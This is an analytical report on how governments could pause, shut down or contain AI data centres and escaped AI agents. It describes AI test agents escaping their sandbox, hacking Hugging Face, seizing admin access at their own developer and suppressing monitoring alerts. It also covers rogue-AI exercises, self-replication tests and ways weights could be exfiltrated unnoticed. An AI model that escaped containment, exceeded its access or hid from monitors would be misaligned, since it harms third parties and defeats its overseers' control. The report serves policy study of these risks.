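The audit may matter more than the pause, because it collects facts an official would need to shut down an AI site quickly. ERCOT asked more than 250 questions about each project, and developers had to disclose who owned it and where its power would come from. About 95% of the projects have answered. The public will see much less of this information. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, but by December 3 only six projects had indicated that they were willing, so ERCOT dropped its request for exact coordinates and will publish counties instead (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)). It plans to finish the audit by December 10.

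### Has any government turned off a working AI site?

No public report up to early December 2026 describes a government ordering a working AI data center to shut down because of what its AI systems did. The Dutch raids took ordinary servers, the power cut at Amazon's Emirati site was a response to a fire, and the June letter to Anthropic left the machines running.

A lawsuit in Mississippi could come closer. The Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but it gets power from gas turbines at a plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued the site's owner, SpaceXAI (called xAI in the court papers), for running the plant without the permits that the federal Clean Air Act requires. That month the plant had at least 27 turbines with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts, equivalent to about 40% of the power that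 Colossus 2's computers use. By October the plant had 69 turbines, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

Mississippi's regulators had said that the turbines needed no permit because they were mobile. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. She found that the Clean Air Act does not let the government end a citizens' lawsuit on its own, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* explains, and she did not consider the national security concerns relevant to that decision. On October 30 she also rejected the company's motion to dismiss and held that turbines parked on trailers were not mobile sources.

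The NAACP has asked for a preliminary injunction to restrain the company while the case continues. The judge had not ruled on the request when The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* covered the October 30 decision. An injunction against the turbines would not require the company to turn off any computers, and the company could bring in other power or run fewer chips. Still, by granting one, a court in one state could sharply reduce computing at an AI site in another, over the federal government's objections.

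The case shows why the executive branch might hesitate, since the Justice Department went to court to keep a plant running that a private group wanted stopped. It also shows that independent judges can take a different view. But the plant was still running at the end of October, more than six months after the suit was filed. That delay may be tolerable for air pollution, but a rogue AI would have finished what it was doing by then.

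Ordinary penalties are unlikely to stop a company this size either. Mississippi is separately seeking up to $6.1 million from SpaceXAI for starting construction at three sites without a stormwater permit, according to ServerNews' *SpaceXAI грозит штраф $6,1 млн за строительство ЦОД в Миссисипи*. Its parent, SpaceX, took in $7.5 billion from AI in the third quarter, so the fine would equal less than two hours of that revenue.

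### Refusing, pausing and closing

| Decision | Who loses | Rough cost for a site like Abilene | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new site | Developers, landowners and towns that expected tax revenue | Planning costs and income that never arrives | New York, 2026 |
| Pause a working site | The owner, the AI company and its users | About half a billion dollars a month | Kazakhstan's miners, 2022 |
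| Close a site for good | The same people, plus lenders and permanent staff | Up to $31 billion, less whatever the owner can resell | China's miners, 2021 |

Refusing a data center before it is built causes the least disruption because nobody depends on it yet, but politicians still find it hard. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Developers have also begun suing local governments over bans, claiming that officials exceeded their authority or denied them due process, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

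Refusal also does nothing about AI systems that are already running, and it can weaken a government's position later. The data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. If a developer builds in Ohio instead, New York's governor cannot cut that site's power. China's ban likewise put the machines that moved to the United States and Kazakhstan beyond the reach of Chinese police.

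A pause is expensive, but a government can keep it short and reverse it if the alarm was false. Closing a site for good makes sense only if the danger lies in the site itself, as with a criminal host, or if the government wants less AI computing altogether. The owner of a closed AI site could recover some money by selling the chips, as Chinese miners did with theirs, but the chips would then run AI systems elsewhere. To prevent this, a government would have to buy or confiscate the chips, and could face compensation claims either way.

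None of the recent American measures affected a working data center, so we can infer little from them about whether a governor would order a pause. The closest thing to evidence is Hochul's change of mind, which took two months of public pressure without an accident. A serious accident would presumably make a governor act faster.

### Would a government act once the harm was plain?

People who expect governments to act point out that states have given up much more than $5 billion a year after a disaster. Nuclear reactors supplied almost 30% of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. By May 2012 none was running, because each had gone offline, most for routine inspection, and local leaders and regulators would not let operators restart them. Japan imported more gas and asked people to save power. On this view, if an AI system killed people or wrecked a bank, a government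 would find the money and the legal argument to act within hours, even if its leaders now say they will never slow down.

A government's dependence on an AI system may grow faster than the evidence that the system is dangerous. Suppose a warning has probability *p* of being true, leaving the system on would do harm *H* if it is true, and stopping the system costs *C* either way. If stopping the system prevents the harm, a government that weighs only these factors should act when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the possible harm is $100 billion and pausing one campus for a month costs $500 million, any probability above 0.5% justifies the pause. Once hospitals, banks and the army run on the system, a pause might cost $50 billion, and the same government would wait until it thought the warning was more likely true than not.

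But the formula can also support the optimists' view. A system that runs the banks can do more damage to them, so *H* grows along with *C*, and the evidence a government needs may hardly change. That evidence depends on how much worse a hostile system would be than no system. If the two are nearly as bad because the country can no longer function without the system, officials will leave it on and hope. But stopping it remains worthwhile on fairly weak evidence if people could take the work back, even slowly and expensively.

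Japan could do without its reactors largely because it still had gas and oil plants. For an AI system, the equivalent would be staff who can still do the work, or a second model from another company that doesn't share the first one's fault. A bank that had dismissed its loan officers could not quickly rehire them. The Pentagon is probably in an easier position, since it could switch to another supplier's model if it had prepared to. The government's argument for protecting the Southaven turbines was specifically about Grok, which suggests that nobody had a replacement ready, or that the lawyers wanted to give that impression.

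Governments can change some of these costs in advance. They could require essential services to rehearse a week without their main AI system, which would show how high *C* had become and give managers a reason to lower it. They could also copy the Chinese NDRC and judge officials by whether they act. Otherwise, officials who can order a pause will have personal reasons to wait, because shutting down a harmless system will bring lawsuits and angry customers, while those who ignore a true warning can usually say the evidence was unclear.

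## AI agents that act on other people's machines

To stop an AI agent by shutting down a data center, a government has to know which data center the agent is running in. AI agents can break into computers over the internet while running on chips in a data center unknown to the victim. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. For about a week, neither company knew whose agents they were.

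### Who knew what in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never meant to release, could attack computers. The agents were supposed to stay in a test environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. The dates below come from both companies' accounts.

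| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert points to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet | |
| July 11–13 | Agents use Hugging Face's systems from OpenAI's test environment | Staff detect the intruder and shut it out |
| July 16 | | The company discloses the attack and reports it to law enforcement |
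| July 17 | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data is safe | |
| July 19 | A new alert shows agents misbehaving on OpenAI's own network | |
| July 20 | Staff connect the agents to the attack and stop the tests | Staff confirm that the stolen credentials match |
| July 21 | The company announces that the agents were its own | |
| July 29 | Staff find and shut down one more version of the research model | |

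Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. They ran an open model on their own machines because commercial models had refused to help with logs full of real attack commands. Hugging Face still could not identify the model behind the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

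OpenAI found out almost by accident, when its investigators came across Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which Willison (2026) calls his favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Each company had been investigating the same attack from its own side.

OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's staff and software with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But this only removed the agents from Hugging Face's machines, while the chips that ran them stayed on. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's tests took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The agents were stopped at their source a week after Hugging Face had protected itself. As far as is known, no independent study of that week has been published. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on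 how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous behavior in AI models, but asked them to cover only July 7 to 13.

OpenAI had full control of these machines and still took nine days to find every running version of its own model. According to its technical report, staff stopped the tests on July 20, had shut down all known work with the research model's family by July 23, and ended related training on July 25. On July 29 they found another version still running with little traffic. Police with a warrant for the building would probably need longer than OpenAI did.

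Police tracing the attack back from Hugging Face would also have reached the wrong places first. The agents relayed some of their traffic through a machine that an uninvolved customer rented from the cloud company Modal, and stored tools in a stranger's account at another company. Cutting off those services would have harmed their customers and left the agents running. The attack records also contained the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, so investigators could have called OpenAI before July 20, which would have been much more useful than a raid.

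### What governments did about it

No public account describes a government helping to stop the agents. Perez observes that stopping them depended on a private firm's defenses, not on any law written for AI. Official responses came later and concerned the company's conduct.

- Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law, as Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports.
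- On September 9 members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee sent questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Clough (2026), in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).
- On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company.

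The California case is the most serious because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The order would bind OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, wherever its machines are. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and argues that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by a whole community. But he filed the suit 126 days after the attack ended, and no court has yet ruled on his claims.

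According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it acknowledged more than 80 to Bonta's investigators. Police with access to the machines might have missed this. The figures come from the company's own reports, and not all the incidents necessarily involved attacks on outsiders. The count may also be incomplete, since Bonta notes that the company found in the autumn that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts.

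The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can arrive at a higher count, for example by counting each person a company misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the practices. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

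In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why nobody brought criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the episode with the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988, and it spread across thousands of computers and disabled many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the worm to enter computers without permission, even if he had not meant to cause damage.

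The comparison fails on intent. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face, and the act punishes reckless damage only when the entry was intentional. An executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that description doesn't easily fit a company whose agents break in on their own. A prosecutor might have a stronger case based on the June 27 decision to let the test continue, though the staff who made it probably did not foresee an attack on another company.

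Schneier also suggests that the incident would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, nobody could publicly rule out that it had.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia had even less control over the agents that entered its systems. In June 2026, OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, Bonta alleges in his complaint (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). The case concerns a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the access until September, and a hearing followed in October. Australia did not host the AI system, so its police could not enter the data center and its grid operator could not cut the power.

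Australia, as the harmed state, can take the portal offline, order its telecom carriers to block the traffic, and prosecute people who break into Australian computers from abroad if it can take them into custody. In serious criminal cases, Australia's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States also lets its investigators order logs directly from American providers, but it gives them no power to make a company stop a model. The quickest way to stop the model would be to call OpenAI, which wants to keep selling its services in Australia.

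International law offers a claim against the state where the machines are located. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court ruled that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this rule binds them when the harm travels over computer networks. Such a claim would not have helped in June unless American officials knew what the agents were doing, and there is no public sign that they did.

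Going three months without notice matters more than any of these legal limits, because a state can't use even its weakest powers against an intrusion that nobody has told it about.

### How officials handled a rogue AI in RAND's exercises

The research organization RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how American decision-makers might respond to an attack whose source was unknown. It ran the exercise four times over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results that October. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser who had called the meeting.

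| Participants | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, similar attacks occur worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

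The participants wanted to respond very differently depending on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States would have struggled to mobilize against China while seeking its help. In July 2026, identifying the attacker took about as long as it had in the exercise, and the answer came from the company that owned the agents.

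So the participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, and named three: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Isolation is a good candidate because it is easy to reverse, but it still requires some idea of which data center to isolate. The trail from Hugging Face led first to other companies' services, and a government that isolated every provider in the trail would have had much to regret.

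The participants judged the government's ability to shut down cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as robots, vehicles and water pumps, to be poor. Thousands of companies make and use these machines, some of them abroad, and several participants thought each machine would need a physical off switch because an attacker could disable one that works through software. A data center is easier to stop because it is large, stays in one place and has a known owner, so the judgment applies less strongly to AI campuses. It would apply fully to an AI system that had spread onto small machines.

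The participants also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the attackers reached it, but they had no list of which systems to cut off. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, whose entries, such as "energy," are too broad to identify specific systems. They also asked for estimates of how emergency measures would affect the economy. One group pointed out that a rogue AI might already control the telephone networks the participants would need to give the orders.

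These findings are participants' opinions, which RAND's notetakers recorded during discussion and its analysts sorted. Two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, and only the last session consisted entirely of current or former government people. The scenario had the AI spread worldwide before anyone could act against it, so it couldn't test whether isolating a data center on the first day would have prevented that. When participants said it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively, they were partly reacting to a premise RAND gave them.

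### Once a model can be copied

As far as public accounts show, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took credentials and data but did not copy their own model weights out of OpenAI, so stopping them at OpenAI was enough to stop them completely. A model whose weights had been copied elsewhere would not depend on any one company's machines.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and copying is central to his argument. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. He estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. The table applies his argument to successive stages of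 a model's life.

| Where the model is | What a government would have to control |
|---|---|
| In training | A few large data centers |
| Finished, with its developer | All the developer's machines and every saved copy |
| Shared with a limited group | The same, plus each recipient and anyone they passed it to |
| Published or stolen | Every cluster of a few chips that can run it |
| Able to obtain machines for itself | The same clusters, while the system adapts to attempts to stop it |

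Deleting the model doesn't return a government to an earlier stage, because the government can't prove that no copy remains. Training leaves many copies, on the chips and in checkpoints, and a company might also keep one secretly. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control and considers five almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can survive on its own.

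He would therefore have governments act before the training is finished. States would agree to ban training runs above a set size, gather all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centers, and inspect one another. If they didn't trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors check. That last step suits a host state's power over its territory, because it is far easier for an inspector to confirm that a hall has no electricity than to tell what a running program is doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an earlier paper by Barnett and two colleagues, sets out the technical measures that a coordinated halt would need.

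Improvements in training methods weaken this plan over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, a run of the same length in two years would take about 11,000 chips at the low rate, still enough to fill a large building, but only 28 at the high rate. This range is too wide to tell how long large sites will remain a useful place to stop dangerous training.

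### What a few copies could do

Some people accept that a model can escape but doubt that it would matter much, because a few copies running on a few chips can do only a little work. Barnett partly agrees. He notes that some AI systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm, and that a model that is dangerous only when it uses a lot of computing to think may need large clusters that governments already monitor.

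How much computing the agents need depends on the job. In the table, each copy of a trillion-parameter model again runs on two eight-chip servers and handles 50 agents at once. The figure of 50 is a guess that could easily be several times too high or too low.

| Agents working at once | Copies of the model | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700, as in the attack on Hugging Face | 14 | 224 | 0.28 MW |
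| 10,000 | 200 | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 320,000 | 400 MW |

A host state could find a 400-megawatt campus and turn it off, so the skeptics are right about the last row. But an attack like July's needs only a few racks. At two dollars per chip-hour, 224 chips would cost about $27,000 for the attack's two and a half days. The true cost was probably higher, since OpenAI says its models used substantial computing just to get out. Many small companies could afford even ten times that amount.

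A few copies can also become many if they can pay for or steal more machines. Renting the 16 chips needed to run one copy costs about $23,000 a month. If each copy earned twice that, the number of copies could double every month. It would reach a thousand in ten months, and those copies would draw about 20 megawatts, spread over many providers. Stealing cloud accounts would be quicker, because a single business account with permission to rent 20 AI servers could run ten copies at once.

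Published tests of self-replication are older than today's best models and cover only parts of the process. In late 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models with about 70 billion parameters had made working copies of themselves in 5 and 9 out of 10 trials. The researchers supplied the computer, so the models did not have to find or pay for one. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covered more of what an escaped model would have to do. The institute found that models could rent cloud machines and steal weights that had simple protection, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. It concluded that no model it tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

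The agents in July 2026 could do more than that in several respects. They found working credentials, ran programs on other companies' machines, and regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems using keys that earlier agents had left behind. They did not have to rent AI chips under a false name, move a terabyte of weights, and run them elsewhere for months. The same models may be able to do those things easily, but the July attack is not evidence that they can.

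### Finding the copies

An escaping model would be hard to spot in network traffic. A program could send out a terabyte over 30 days at about three megabits a second, which is less than streaming a high-definition film uses. Compressing the weights would reduce the traffic further. Companies can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold their weights, which is probably a better safeguard than asking telecom carriers to notice the transfer afterwards.

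The chips are easier to watch than the file. Barnett proposes that new AI chips should work only if they securely confirm their location, and that governments should steer small customers towards renting chips from large cloud providers instead of buying them. Most chips would then stay in a limited number of known buildings. The renting proposal has a weakness, because the agents in July were good at using other people's accounts.

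The number of copies a government must find depends on its goal. Suppose a rogue AI has copies at 50 sites and the authorities have a 95% chance of stopping each one. On average they stop all but two or three, which removes nearly all the AI's capacity to do harm that month. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that they stop every copy is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Repeated searches can still win. If each search stops a share *p* of the copies, and the survivors multiply by a factor *g* before the next one, the population changes by a factor of *g*(1 − *p*) every round. It shrinks when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*:

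- If the copies double between searches, the authorities have to stop more than half each time.
- If they multiply tenfold, the authorities have to stop more than 90%.

Criminal networks that rebuild after police raids pose a similar problem. The formula is somewhat optimistic, because the copies that survive a search are likely to be the best hidden, so *p* would fall from one round to the next. Copies in a country that refuses to search would never be stopped. But every copy needs scarce chips, and providers that have suffered one theft will guard them better, which slows the growth. States' power over buildings would then work like disease control, where the authorities keep the number of copies down without ever being sure that it has reached zero.

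### Last resorts

If the copies multiplied faster than states could find them, states would be left with only measures that affect whole regions. Michael Vermeer, who worked on RAND's exercises, examined three such measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, November 2025): a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a worldwide internet shutdown, and software that would hunt the AI or crowd it off its machines. He did not find a reliable solution among them.

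The pulse comes from a nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere. Its radiation knocks electrons out of air molecules, and the moving electrons emit a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics anywhere in the weapon's line of sight. From a height of 400 kilometers, the pulse reaches about 2,200 kilometers in every direction, though not with equal strength. When the United States detonated such a weapon over the Pacific in 1962, street lights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away. A pulse strong enough to stop data centers would probably also cripple the power grid, hospitals and water supply across the region. Barnett adds that the attack might still fail, because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

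An internet shutdown would contain the copies without stopping them, as cutting a single site's cables would. Each state can order its own carriers to disconnect, so a worldwide shutdown would need nearly all governments to act together, and satellite links would have to be cut too. A shutdown would also stop payments and much of the communication officials need to organize the search for the copies. Some participants in the RAND exercises wanted separate, secure communications for emergencies, and a government would have to build those before it could safely cut the rest.

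Hunting software does less damage if it works, but it has to enter computers in other countries without their owners' permission. Governments that object to foreign hacking would object to this too, and a mistake in the software could cause the same kind of harm as the AI it targets.
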